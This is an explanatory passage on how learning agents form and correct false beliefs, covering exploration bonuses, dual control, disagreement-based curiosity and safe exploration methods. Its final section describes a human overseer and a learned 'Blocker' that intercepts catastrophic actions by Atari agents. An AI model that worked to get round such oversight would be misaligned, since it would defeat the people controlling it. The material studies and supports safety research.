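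Keskin and Zeevi prove that incomplete learning can occur even when the unknown number, θ, fluctuates, so a changing market may not reveal the mistake. In the example, the number of customers lost per unit of price could change every week, and a seller charging exactly 10 would see no sign of it. Small deliberate changes in price help because they make sales depend on θ again. A steady drift in θ away from the uninformative value can also help, if it is faster than a critical rate.

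Keskin and Zeevi trace the history back to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, like the two routes. Robbins recognized in 1952 that an agent that always picks the option with the best average so far can get stuck on an inferior one. In 1974, Rothschild showed that even an agent that perfectly weighs the future value of information, and discounts later rewards, may never identify the best option. At some point, the agent expects to gain less from another trial than it would give up, so it is right to stop experimenting.

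So an agent stuck with a false belief hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Rothschild's agent accounted for what it could learn from trying an action again, but bad luck still left it with a false belief. The robots on the two routes didn't account for what a second trip along B might teach them, and many of them would have gained from making one.

### Hot stoves and learning traps

Psychologists and organization theorists found the effect in people. They call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

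Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, use the effect to explain why people and organizations often seem to dislike risk and resist change. They show that learners who simply repeat what has worked can behave this way without the cautious preferences usually assumed. For example, 46% of the robots on the two routes settle for a certain 5 points over a gamble that averages 8. These robots only compare averages, though an observer might conclude that they dislike risk. The effect is strongest for risky options because an option that always gives the same reward can't give a misleading first result.

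Denrell and Le Mens illustrate the asymmetry with restaurants in their book chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023). People go back to restaurants they liked, so they soon find out if the first good meal was an exception, but they rarely find out if a bad first meal was an exception because they don't go back.

A learner can keep a false belief about an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who only choose an option less often when they think it is inferior. A low estimate leads to a smaller sample, which corrects the estimate less than a larger sample would. Occasional random trips along B therefore seem a less satisfactory remedy. They let the estimate recover eventually, but at any given time underestimates are still more common than they should be.

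It is less clear how much of real human behaviour the hot stove effect explains. According to Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, earlier studies of people learning from experience had reached mixed conclusions about it.

All these cases start with bad luck or a bad initial estimate. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) describes a trap that needs neither. It defines a learning trap as a false belief that persists despite extensive experience, and the trap it studies comes from selective attention, the habit of using only some features of a situation to make predictions.

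Suppose a person decides whether to open packages that come in two colours and two shapes. Opening a package always loses 1 point if it is both blue and square, and always earns 1 point otherwise. Leaving it unopened earns nothing. A person who opens a few blue squares may conclude that all blue packages are bad and stop opening them. Every package they still open earns 1 point, so the rule seems to work perfectly, but they never find out that blue circles are good. If the four combinations are equally common, they miss a third of the available points, earning an average of 0.5 per package instead of 0.75.

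In this case, generalization creates the false belief. The person applies a result for blue squares to blue circles, much as a robot's network might apply its data on old ramps to a resurfaced one. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015), Rich and Gureckis contrast this with earlier work on the hot stove effect, which mostly concerned a single option with random outcomes. In that situation, trying the same option more times would correct an average skewed by bad luck. But someone with the wrong rule about blue packages has to open a different kind of package, and may not know which kind.

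Rich and Gureckis used simulations to find which kinds of agent and environment produce the trap, then ran experiments with people. Participants reliably fell into it, even when the experimenters made changes that should have helped. When participants could see the results of packages they left unopened, they paid attention to both features. This is good evidence that people kept the false rule because they hadn't seen those results, not because they couldn't learn the right rule.

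People also differ in how easily they fall into such traps. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, researchers gave preschoolers, young schoolchildren and adults a task in which avoiding losses led to a wrong conclusion. The children explored more than the adults and learned the task's true structure better. Exploring can lose points, so the adults' caution may have been reasonable by their own standards.

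### Beliefs about other agents

Several agents' false beliefs can survive together in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993). In this state, each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they all play this way. Players may still be wrong about how others would respond if they did something else, but they never see anything that contradicts these beliefs because they never try it.

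For example, two robots often meet at a narrow doorway. The first always waits because its model predicts that the second won't stop. The second would stop if it saw the first in the doorway, but the doorway is always clear, so it drives through. The first robot sees what it predicted and keeps waiting.

This defines a stable state but, unlike Borkar and Varaiya's theorem, doesn't predict that learners will reach it. The false belief is also about how another agent would react, which is harder to learn from passive observation than the condition of a ramp. A robot can look at a ramp as it passes, but it can see how the other robot reacts to someone in the doorway only when someone is there.

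An agent can sometimes make up for the missing observation by reasoning about the other agent. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a stricter version of the concept, in which players use information about one another's payoffs to predict what they would do. If the waiting robot knows that a collision would give the other robot a very low payoff, it can infer that the other robot would probably stop. This is another case of generalization correcting a belief that the agent never tests.

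### When the belief does no harm

Many beliefs that an agent never tests are true. A robot that avoids a pit because it predicts it would fall is right to stay away, even if it has never fallen in. But the agent can't use its own data to distinguish such a belief from a false one that persists because the agent avoids testing it. If a robot hasn't crossed a ramp recently, its replay buffer looks the same whether the ramp is slippery or safe.

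A false belief may also cause very little loss. The loss is the difference in value between the best action and the chosen one, multiplied by the number of times the agent makes the choice. A robot that will be scrapped after two more trips will lose an average of 6 points by avoiding route B, so a test would hardly be worth arranging. But a fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 20 trips a day would lose 60,000 points a day from the same belief. Testing is worth more when many agents share the model or when it will be used for years.

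Some false beliefs don't affect decisions. In *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) give an exact account of this for control problems like the corridor robot's. They call an error invisible if data collected under the best policy can't reveal it, and harmless if it has no significant effect on the cost of the agent's chosen policy. The corridor robot's error was invisible under its own policy, but it was harmful because steering had a cost.

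If steering carried no penalty, the best policy would cancel the whole distance at every step, with u = −(a/b)x. This policy depends only on the ratio of a to b, so a robot that believes both numbers are twice their true size will still steer correctly. It can't learn the two numbers separately from its own driving, and it doesn't need to in order to follow the best policy.

Vignola and colleagues show that when every invisible error is harmless, an agent that explores briefly and then trusts its estimates has a total extra cost over T steps that grows no faster than the square of log T. For a family of systems that includes one where an invisible error does harm, every algorithm's worst-case extra cost grows at least as fast as √T. For a million steps, the square of log T is about 190 and √T is 1,000, though the actual costs also depend on constants that differ between problems. The result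 requires the agent to start with a controller that keeps the system stable, so in practice someone must already have learned enough about the system to provide one.

The trap also does little harm when the agent can get the missing evidence without choosing the action. A trader can look up the price of shares she didn't buy and easily discover that her forecast was wrong, but a bank that refuses a loan never sees whether the applicant would have repaid it. The delivery robot is between these two cases. Its camera may show other robots crossing the ramp in the rain, or a cleaning crew may close the corridor for an afternoon and force it to use the ramp itself. If neither happens, its prediction about the ramp won't change.

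## Choosing real actions for what they teach

An agent can choose a real action partly for what its outcome will teach, which researchers call exploration. The robots that gave up on route B didn't do this. A trip that probably yields less reward today can still be the better choice if its result improves enough later trips.

### Beliefs as part of the state

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum set out the problem in 1960 and called it dual control, because a controller's commands both steer a system and reveal how it responds. Klenske and Hennig (2015) explain in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary adaptive controller uses only past observations, while a dual controller also plans for the observations it will make later.

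They show why this matters with a system like the robot in the corridor, whose next distance from its target is ax + bu plus noise. This time the robot knows a, but for b, its response to the steering command u, it has only an estimate with mean μ and variance σ². A certainty-equivalent controller ignores the variance and steers with

u = −aμx / (U + μ²)

where U is the price of steering. A cautious controller allows for errors in the estimate and steers with

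u = −aμx / (U + σ² + μ²)

Suppose σ² is 8, and a, μ, x, U and the variance of the noise are all 1. The first controller's command is −0.5 and the second's is −0.1. After one step, the first controller's σ² has fallen to 2.7, though only as a side effect of steering. The second's has fallen only to 7.4, because a weak command reveals little about how strongly the robot responds. As σ² grows, the cautious command approaches zero and learning stops. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

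An agent can plan its own learning if its belief is part of the state. This is the Bayes-adaptive formulation, which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) gives in this form (with β for the belief):

V(s, β) = max [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, β, a) V(s′, β′) ]

The maximum is over actions and the sum is over possible next states. The belief β assigns a probability to each version of the environment the agent considers possible, and β′ is the belief after the agent has seen s′. An informative action leads to beliefs that allow better decisions, which makes V(s′, β′) higher on average. The equation therefore includes exactly the value that information will have for later choices, without a separate bonus.

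### What another trip along B is worth

Suppose the robot knows that route A pays 5, and that route B is either good or bad. A good B pays 12 points with probability 2/3, and a bad B pays 12 with probability 1/6. Otherwise B pays nothing. A good B is therefore worth 8 points per trip and a bad one is worth 2. The two are equally likely at first, so B is worth 5 on average and the first trip along it costs nothing compared with A. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs:

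| Results on B so far | Probability that B is good | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 5 |
| 0 | 2/7 | 3.71 |
| 0, then 12 | 8/13 | 5.69 |
| 0, then 0 | 4/29 | 2.83 |

After one reward of 0, another trip along B earns an average of 3.71 points, which is 9/7 of a point less than the 5 from A. With probability 13/42, the trip earns 12, B then looks better than A by 9/13 of a point, and the robot takes B from then on. If the trip earns 0, the robot goes back to A and gains nothing. The average gain on each later trip is therefore 13/42 × 9/13 = 3/14 of a point. If the robot makes one test and then commits to a route, the test is worth making when more than six trips remain after it.

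A robot that doesn't have to commit can do better, because it can return to A if B yields 12 on the test but then yields 0. This option makes the test worthwhile even when only five trips follow it.

After two payoffs of 0, the robot has to plan further ahead to see any value in a test. A single 12 would raise B's expected payoff only to 4.34, which is below 5, so one test can't change the robot's choice and is worth nothing by itself. But the robot could plan to try B again and, if the payoff is 12, try it once more. This plan is worthwhile if at least 21 trips remain after the two tests.

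*Knowledge is reward* (2021) uses a T-shaped maze in which information is worth much more. One arm of the T gives 1 point per time step and the other takes away 7, and a cue at the opposite end of the maze shows which is which. An agent that guessed would lose 3 points per step on average, so it should look at the cue first. After that, more information has no value because it could not change the agent's choice.

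The value of a test also falls as time runs out. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) studies agents that have a limited number of steps to learn how an environment works. The best policy changes with the number of steps left. Ordinary Q-learning can't represent this because it learns one policy for all time steps.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

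The two-route problem is easy because the robot's whole belief is a single number. Most agents are uncertain about thousands of transitions at once. *VariBAD* (2019) gives two reasons why exact planning fails in such cases. The agent often can't compute its updated belief, and even with the correct belief it usually can't search through all the beliefs it might hold later. According to *Learning is planning* (2012), the number of possible belief states grows exponentially with the length of the history the agent considers. With four actions and ten possible results per step, there are 40 possible histories after one step and about 10 million billion after ten.

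Even small problems can be hard. In Klenske and Hennig's steering example, only one number is unknown, but when the robot plans just two steps ahead, the expected cost it has to minimize has no closed formula.

Researchers have found several ways to approximate the solution. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) searches through a sample of the possibilities. VariBAD trains a policy together with a network that infers which environment the agent is in, so the agent doesn't need to plan when it acts. Ni and colleagues' two-lever agent learned to experiment in a similar way.

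Even the exact solution is best only relative to the agent's initial belief. If that belief assigns zero probability to a new surface on the ramp, the agent will see no value in checking for one.

### A bonus for actions long untried

Most practical agents don't calculate the value of information. They add a bonus to actions that might be informative. Dyna-Q+, the agent that found the shortcut in Sutton's maze, records how many time steps τ have passed since it last took each action in each state. When it plans, it replaces the predicted reward r with

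r + κ√τ

where κ is a small constant. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Sutton's work as the first to use an exploration bonus.

The agent adds the bonus to simulated experience, so planning carries it back to earlier squares, just as it does with a predicted reward. The bonus for an untried move five squares away raises the value of every step that leads there. The agent can then plan a route to the gap, which random moves would almost never find.

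Suppose the delivery robot uses this bonus and counts τ in wet trips. Its model gives the ramp a value of −14.5 and the corridor −5, so it tries the ramp when κ√τ exceeds 9.5. This happens after 91 trips if κ is 1 and after 23 if κ is 2, so doubling κ makes the tests about four times as frequent. If the ramp still has its old surface, each test scores 9.5 points less on average than taking the corridor.

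κ has no standard value, so an engineer has to choose it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reran the blocking maze with κ set to 0.0001, which gives a bonus of 0.01 after 10,000 steps. *Simultaneous active parameter estimation and control using sampling-based Bayesian reinforcement learning* (2017) objects to such heuristic terms because the designer, not the algorithm, decides how much to explore. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski instead derive bonuses from an approximation to dual control. Their method needs a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty about the world and a rule for turning that uncertainty into behaviour.

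Once the robot tries the ramp, a single clean crossing corrects its model, because Dyna-Q+ stores only the latest result of each action.

### Optimism and sampling

False beliefs tend to last when they are pessimistic and to disappear when they are optimistic. An agent can take advantage of this by being optimistic on purpose. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Q̂(s, a) + c · u(s, a)

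where Q̂ is the estimated value, u measures how uncertain that estimate is, and c sets the degree of optimism. If the action turns out well, the agent has found something good. If it turns out badly, the result lowers the estimate.

In the simplest version, the agent assumes that any untried action leads straight to the goal. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) describes an environment where random exploration takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps to reach the goal even once, but an agent that makes this assumption needs only on the order of n². For n = 20, that is about a million steps against 400, leaving constants aside. A world model still helps an agent that already explores well. In the survey's maze comparison, where every learning method used this form of optimism, Dyna, which uses a world model, needed 62,000 steps of experience to find the best policy.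 That was about a tenth as many as Q-learning needed, though Dyna used six times as much computation.

Optimism works badly where mistakes cause serious harm. In the grid with the pit, a robot that assumes every untried move leads to the goal would drive into the pit on its first move.

MuZero's search formula also favours actions with few visits, but it counts simulated visits. This makes the search explore the model more widely but doesn't lead the agent to test the model against the environment.

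Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, uses chance instead of a bonus. The agent randomly draws one version of the environment according to its belief and acts as if that version were true. After one payoff of 0 on route B, the robot draws "good" with probability 2/7 and takes B. After two zeros, the probability is 4/29. Its belief about B doesn't change while it takes A, so it will eventually try B again. With enough trips, it will find out which kind of route B is, while 46% of the robots that compared averages never did.

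Sampling doesn't account for the time remaining. On its last trip, the robot still takes B with probability 2/7, although it can no longer use what it learns, and this lowers its score by 0.37 points on average. Klenske and Hennig accept that bonuses and posterior sampling can perform well when an agent repeats a task from the start many times, but point out that neither method models how an action will change the agent's later beliefs. This omission matters most in a single continuing trial, where the agent can't count on returning to a familiar state.

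### Disagreement as a reward

An agent that learns from images will almost never see exactly the same state twice, so it can't simply count visits. It can train several networks and look for actions on which their predictions differ. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) uses the variance of these predictions as a reward for exploring. Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built on top of Dreamer, adds planning to the same idea. The agent receives no task rewards while it explores, and it repeats four steps:

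1. Train the world model on all the data so far.
2. Train five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the current latent state and action.
3. Train an exploration policy inside the world model, with the disagreement of the five networks as its reward.
4. Run this policy in the environment and add the results to the data.

The reward for action a in state s is

D(s, a) = Σ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

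where μₖ is the prediction of network k, μ̄ is the average prediction, and K is the number of networks. If the predictions are 8, 3, 9, 2 and 8, the reward is 10.5. If all five are 5, it is zero. As the networks train on new data from a region, their predictions converge and the reward there disappears.

Sekar and colleagues show that this disagreement approximates the expected information gain, which is the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the true model. For the next flip of an ordinary coin, both quantities are one bit, so the gain is zero. For the coin from the workshop that makes only two-headed and two-tailed coins, the total uncertainty is also one bit, but no randomness would remain, so the gain is one bit.

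The world model also lets the agent predict which states will be informative before it visits them. Many curious agents receive their reward only after they reach a surprising state, so they learn to return to places that have already surprised them. Plan2Explore can use its model to plan a route to a state it has never seen. It did better than a version of the same agent that could look only one step beyond its recorded states.

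Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images. After the agent had explored, they gave it a task and trained a policy entirely inside its world model. This policy did nearly as well as a Dreamer agent that had received task rewards throughout. Plan2Explore's model was also more general, because an agent that practises one task collects data mostly about the actions that suit that task. When they trained a Dreamer agent to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, its data were almost useless for making the cheetah run backwards or do either of two flips, while Plan2Explore's data supported all four tasks.

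*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 exploration rewards on DreamerV3. On simulated bodies with joint sensors, many of the rewards led to policies as good as those trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game about gathering materials and crafting tools, the best reward led to 51% of the performance of training on the task. More complicated measures of uncertainty didn't necessarily help. Over nine settings, simple disagreement had an average gain of 19.8%, while two more elaborate estimates of information gain had 18.0% and 10.7%.

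In Craftax, agents scored highest after practicing the task if they had first explored with the Never Give Up reward, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that had explored this way scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. But the exploring agent had taken 5 million steps before practice began, so it used more real experience in total. This kind of exploration saves real experience only if several tasks share the resulting model.

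Keller and colleagues also varied how long the task policy trained inside the model before it played the real game. In Craftax, 50,000 updates gave better initial scores than 5,000, but the agent then improved less from real practice. With 500,000 updates, the initial scores were no better and the later improvement was much smaller. They suggest that the policy commits to what the model has already learned, which makes it harder for new experience to change its behaviour. On a simulated walking body with camera images, more training in the model improved both the initial scores and the later improvement.

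Exploration can improve perception as well as control. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a curiosity signal from a world model to guide a robot towards views that will improve its vision model.

### More interaction or longer thinking

A language-model agent can use extra computation to reason longer before each action or to take more actions. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) compared the two on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites. The agent used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, and completed about 23% of the tasks at first.

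In one experiment, researchers increased an agent's interaction with websites by telling it to reconsider whenever it declared a task finished. It could then go back to the website and continue, which raised its success rate to at least 28%. With about the same amount of computation, longer reasoning or a vote among several candidate actions at each step raised the rate by less than 3 percentage points. When told to think longer before an action, the agent changed the action only 15% of the time, and most of those changes only reordered its subtasks.

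Shen and colleagues explain that another step in the environment can provide new information, while longer thinking only reorganizes the information the agent already has. For example, an agent that reasons carefully about one hotel won't learn that the next listing is cheaper. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of new information. Some agents used the extra turn to restate their answer without looking at anything new, and others noticed a mistake that was already visible. The difference of about five points amounts to only around three tasks, although they averaged their baseline over three runs.

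Too many reminders made the agent replace correct answers with wrong ones. Shen and colleagues therefore trained an agent with reinforcement learning, starting with a low limit on the number of steps and gradually raising it. Success rose by 9% on one set of web tasks and 8% on WebArena. The trained agent started new searches or backtracked on difficult tasks and took direct routes on easy ones.

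Results on factual questions fit the same explanation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that some reasoning can help, but the benefit levels off as reasoning increases. An agent that lacks a fact usually has to look it up.

When real actions require a lot of resources, an agent can take only a few and must choose them well. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose changes to how other models are built and trained. Testing a proposal requires a full training run, and they estimate that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical course of reinforcement learning would take more than a million GPU hours. They therefore used a second language model to predict how much each proposal would help. From time to time, they tested the proposals with the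 highest predictions and gave the predictor the measured results.

Without new results from these tests, a predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. With the tests, the trained model's proposals for one class of language models had an average gain of 17.1 (in thousandths of a bit per byte of text), against 6.5 for GPT-6-sol, a much stronger general model. But Lin and colleagues chose the tests by predicted gain rather than uncertainty. This exposes ideas that the predictor overrates but leaves good ideas that it underrates untested. A small reward for variety in the proposals may reduce this problem, but the researchers still choose which ones to run by predicted gain.

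### How exploration goes wrong

An agent that earns a reward for every prediction error may keep seeking out noise. Suppose it predicts a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin. Its squared error is 0.25 on every flip, so it could collect this reward forever without learning anything. Rewarding disagreement among the networks instead avoids this problem once they have enough data, because they all learn to predict 50%. Until then, they may disagree about the coin by chance.

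It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. Plain prediction error gave an average gain of 17.7% across Keller and colleagues' nine settings, close to the 19.8% for disagreement, and it gave the best initial scores in Craftax. These test environments may contain few sources of pure noise. A robot on a street would encounter many more, such as leaves and traffic.

Many other methods use a bonus that shrinks each time the agent repeats an action, for example c/√n after n visits. This bonus fades too early if the environment later changes. If the robot has crossed the ramp 40 times, the ramp's bonus stays at c/√40 while the robot uses the corridor, even if workers replace the ramp's surface. The Dyna-Q+ bonus grows with the time since an action was last tried, so the robot eventually returns to the ramp. But the bonus grows for every neglected action, including those that the robot is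 right to avoid.

Disagreement among the networks fails as an exploration reward when they all make the same mistake, just as it fails as a penalty. If all five wrongly predict a slip on the ramp's new surface, the reward is close to zero and the robot stays away. A bonus based on elapsed time would still send the robot there, because it doesn't depend on the networks.

Finally, the people harmed by an experiment may not be the ones who benefit from it. In the two-route example, the test loses 9/7 of a point now and gains 3/14 of a point on each later trip. If a fleet of 1,000 robots shares the result, the fleet recovers that loss within a few trips. But the loss falls on the customer whose parcel is late, who may never order another. Similarly, a shop that varies its prices to learn about demand charges some customers more than it otherwise would. The usual calculation adds up these gains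 and losses without accounting for who receives them or whether those people agreed. An engineer can give harm to other people more weight in the reward, but choosing that weight is an ethical decision that no measure of uncertainty can settle.

### One term with two signs

MOPO, the offline method that penalizes uncertainty, and an agent that explores can use the same ensemble in opposite ways:

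cautious planner: r − λu

exploring planner: r + cu

Five networks' predictions for one action averaged 6, with a standard deviation of 2.9, and their predictions for another were all 5. The cautious planner chose the second action. With c at 1, an exploring planner adds the standard deviation to the average, so it scores the first action 8.9 and the second 5, and chooses the first.

MOPO and Plan2Explore can both be right because their agents are in different situations. MOPO's agent learns from fixed recordings, so it can't use the outcome of an uncertain action to correct its model. Plan2Explore's agent has no task yet, so the outcome is all it gains from an action. Most deployed agents are somewhere in between, with a task to do now and others to do later.

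An engineer can use disagreement as both a reward and a penalty by training two policies on one world model. Sekar and colleagues, like Keller and colleagues, keep the exploring policy separate from the policy that performs the task. An engineer could penalize the task policy for disagreement and run the exploring policy only where or when errors do little harm. Data from the exploring policy would then reduce the disagreement, and so the penalty.

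Dual control combines caution and exploration in a single decision. Klenske and Hennig computed the best first command for a controller that plans two steps ahead. The controller was more cautious than a certainty-equivalent one, but its best command was not zero, because a small push in either direction would reveal how the system responds. They also point out that the cautious formula is optimal for the last step of any plan, when uncertainty is only a risk because there is no later decision to improve. Earlier in the plan, uncertainty is also an opportunity to learn. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) is part of current work on combining such exploration with safety.

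A planner can also reward disagreement about one prediction and penalize disagreement about another when it evaluates a single action. Suppose the delivery robot's networks disagree about whether a new ramp takes two minutes or four. A trial takes little time and may shorten every later trip, so the planner can add a bonus for this disagreement. If the networks also disagree about whether the robot would tip over onto someone, the planner can add that disagreement to the predicted risk and reject the trial if the total exceeds a limit. The robot would then try ramps whose speed is uncertain, unless it might hurt someone by doing so.

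## Learning about dangerous actions without taking them

An exploration bonus eventually leads the delivery robot to try the ramp. That is reasonable if a slip loses 50 points and dents a parcel. But if the ramp runs beside a drop onto a busy pavement, one slip could kill someone, and no number of faster trips would make up for that. In that case, the robot has to learn about the ramp without an ordinary trial.

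Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that a model-free agent avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. They suggest that an agent with a world model could avoid the action without trying it by generalizing from safe experience, much as chemists avoid some chemicals that nobody has ever touched. The agent can learn such a model from trials just inside a proven limit, near misses, human interventions, and recorded or simulated accidents.

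### Widening a safe region

For example, an engineer may want to know how fast a robot can take a corner before it tips over. Sensors measure the load on its inner wheels as a percentage of the load at rest, to within 2 points, and the robot tips when the load reaches zero. At 1 metre per second, the measured load is 75. The engineer knows that the load falls by at most 1 point for each extra centimetre per second. The true load is at least 73, so it can't reach zero below 1.73 metres per second, and the robot can safely try a speed just under that. The measured load there is 25, which raises the safe limit to 1.96. Just under that speed, the measured load is 4, which raises the safe limit to 1.98. If the robot actually tips at 2 metres per second, it has come very close to its tipping speed without falling.

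Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, apply this reasoning to systems that must be able to recover after every test. Their safe region is a set of states from which the current policy always brings the system back to a goal state. To check this, they use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If every step within the region lowers this function, the system stays in the region and ends up at the goal. The method repeats these steps:

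1. Start with a policy that is known to be safe in a small region.
2. Use the world model's confidence bounds to work out the worst next state that each action could lead to.
3. Keep only the actions whose worst next state is still inside the region.
4. Try the one whose outcome is most uncertain, with the current policy as a backup.
5. Update the model, improve the policy, and find the largest region in which even the worst case moves towards the goal.

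Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no test takes the system out of the safe region. They also prove that, after a finite number of tests, the agent explores at least as much as one that knew the dynamics almost exactly within the region it had already shown to be safe.

The proof needs a starting policy that is already safe, a suitable Lyapunov function, and a well-calibrated model, meaning that its confidence bounds contain the truth with the stated probability. It also needs a known limit on how fast outcomes can change between similar states and actions. For example, suppose that above 1.5 metres per second the robot's parcel slides sideways and suddenly takes 60 points off the inner wheels' load. The robot would tip over on its first test, even though its calculation was correct under the engineer's assumptions.

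Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on balancing a simulated pendulum upright. The initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and left out friction. Over 50 data points, the agent improved its policy and enlarged the safe region, and the pendulum never fell. The theorem requires confidence bounds that hold for all states at once, but the experiment used simpler, weaker bounds that hold for each state separately. The method checks safety on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, the pendulum's angle and speed need 10,000 grid points, but a robot arm with six joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁴.

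Later methods use exploration to choose among safe actions. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) plans optimistically about what the agent could learn and pessimistically about safety. It is provably safe during learning under assumptions about the dynamics and the constraints, and has a practical version that works from images. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) similarly requires the agent's policy to be safe under every model that fits the data, but lets the agent use any one of those models to look for informative states. Visiting those states provides information even if that model turns out to be wrong.

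*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) replaces the Lyapunov function with a cautious policy that the agent has from the start. The agent may take an exploratory action a at time t only if

cost so far + γᵗ Q̂(s, a) < d

where d is the cost budget for the episode and Q̂ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking a and then following the cautious policy. With a budget of 1, a cost so far of 0.4 and no discounting, the agent could take an action with an estimated cost of 0.5 but not one with 0.7. If the model is well calibrated and the other assumptions hold, every episode stays within budget with high probability. SafeDreamer, by contrast, had to have some collisions before it could predict them.

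All these guarantees depend on the confidence bounds, which will be narrow and wrong if they come from networks that share a mistake.

Cautious expansion also can't reach every safe action. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* points out that the safe policies may form separate groups, and an agent that uses only safe policies can't cross from one group to another. In the grid with the pit, the robot could learn about the floor up to the edge, but it would never learn about any safe floor it could reach only by crossing the pit.

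### Near misses and recoveries

A robot that takes a corner with 4% of the normal load on its inner wheels has nearly tipped over. If its log records only whether it fell, the turn counts as a success, just like a slow, stable one. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, reports that developers often discard failed and nearly failed attempts or label them only coarsely. It recommends recording what happened before the failure, when it began, what caused it and how the robot recovered. *WALL-SS* (2026) explains that a world model needs such data because a difference of a millimetre just before contact can determine whether a gripper picks an object up or knocks it over, and successful demonstrations show only the first outcome.

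*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives an agent one policy for its task and another for getting out of danger. A third component, the safety critic, estimates the risk of a future violation, such as a collision:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, E is the average over what happens next, and γ_risk makes distant violations count for less. If γ_risk is 0.8 and a collision is certain in five steps, the risk is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. This exceeds a threshold of 0.3, so the recovery policy would take over.

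The critic learns from what the two policies do together, so a near miss shows whether the recovery worked. If the robot often gets away from a wall safely, the critic's estimate of the risk near that wall falls. The near miss doesn't show what would have happened without the recovery.

The agent needs some real violations before it can estimate this risk, so Thananjeyan and colleagues caused some deliberately, for example by starting the agent in various places and steering it into the nearest obstacle. The agent did much worse when it wasn't trained on this data beforehand. Stopping the critic and the recovery policy from learning during the task hurt performance far less, so most of what they learned about danger came from the deliberate violations. In one task, where a gripper had to remove a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough. This method works well for minor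 accidents like bumps and toppled blocks, but deliberately causing violations is unacceptable when they involve serious harm, such as a robot hitting pedestrians.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations. In six simulated tasks, the ratio was 2 to 20 times as high for their method as for the next best one. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it was 3 times as high, though they ran each method only three times. Violations still occurred, usually when the recovery policy was already in control. In those cases the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avoid it, so the critic's warning could also be used to call a person.

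When the recovery policy overrides an action, Recovery RL trains the task policy as if the agent had taken the action it first proposed. This teaches the task policy what happens when it proposes an action, and without it the agent rarely succeeded. But a world model trained on the same records would wrongly learn that driving at a wall moves the robot away from it. Thananjeyan and colleagues avoid this by keeping a second set of records with the actions the robot actually took.

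Small failures can also teach an agent to avoid larger ones. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot that swung its rear into a cabinet while turning, and from then on checked the whole area its base would sweep. In *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026), a robot that fails to pick up an object from a closed drawer learns to pull the drawer open. It also learns the concept of an open drawer and adds it to the conditions for picking things up. On average, the method succeeded on 70% of tasks that combined familiar elements in new ways.

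### When a person blocks the action

Saunders and colleagues use a person's judgment in place of the accident. Their method works as follows:

1. A person watches the agent at reduced speed. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent gets a penalty.
2. The system records each proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
3. A neural network called the Blocker learns to predict these decisions.
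4. The Blocker replaces the person and keeps watching for as long as the agent runs.

"Trial without Error" tested human oversight of agents in three Atari games, counting one outcome in each as a catastrophe, such as shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. A person then oversaw the agents for 4.5 hours, and a model called the Blocker was trained to imitate that person's decisions about which actions to block. The Blocker prevented every later catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on an agent that had previously been rewarded for causing catastrophes.

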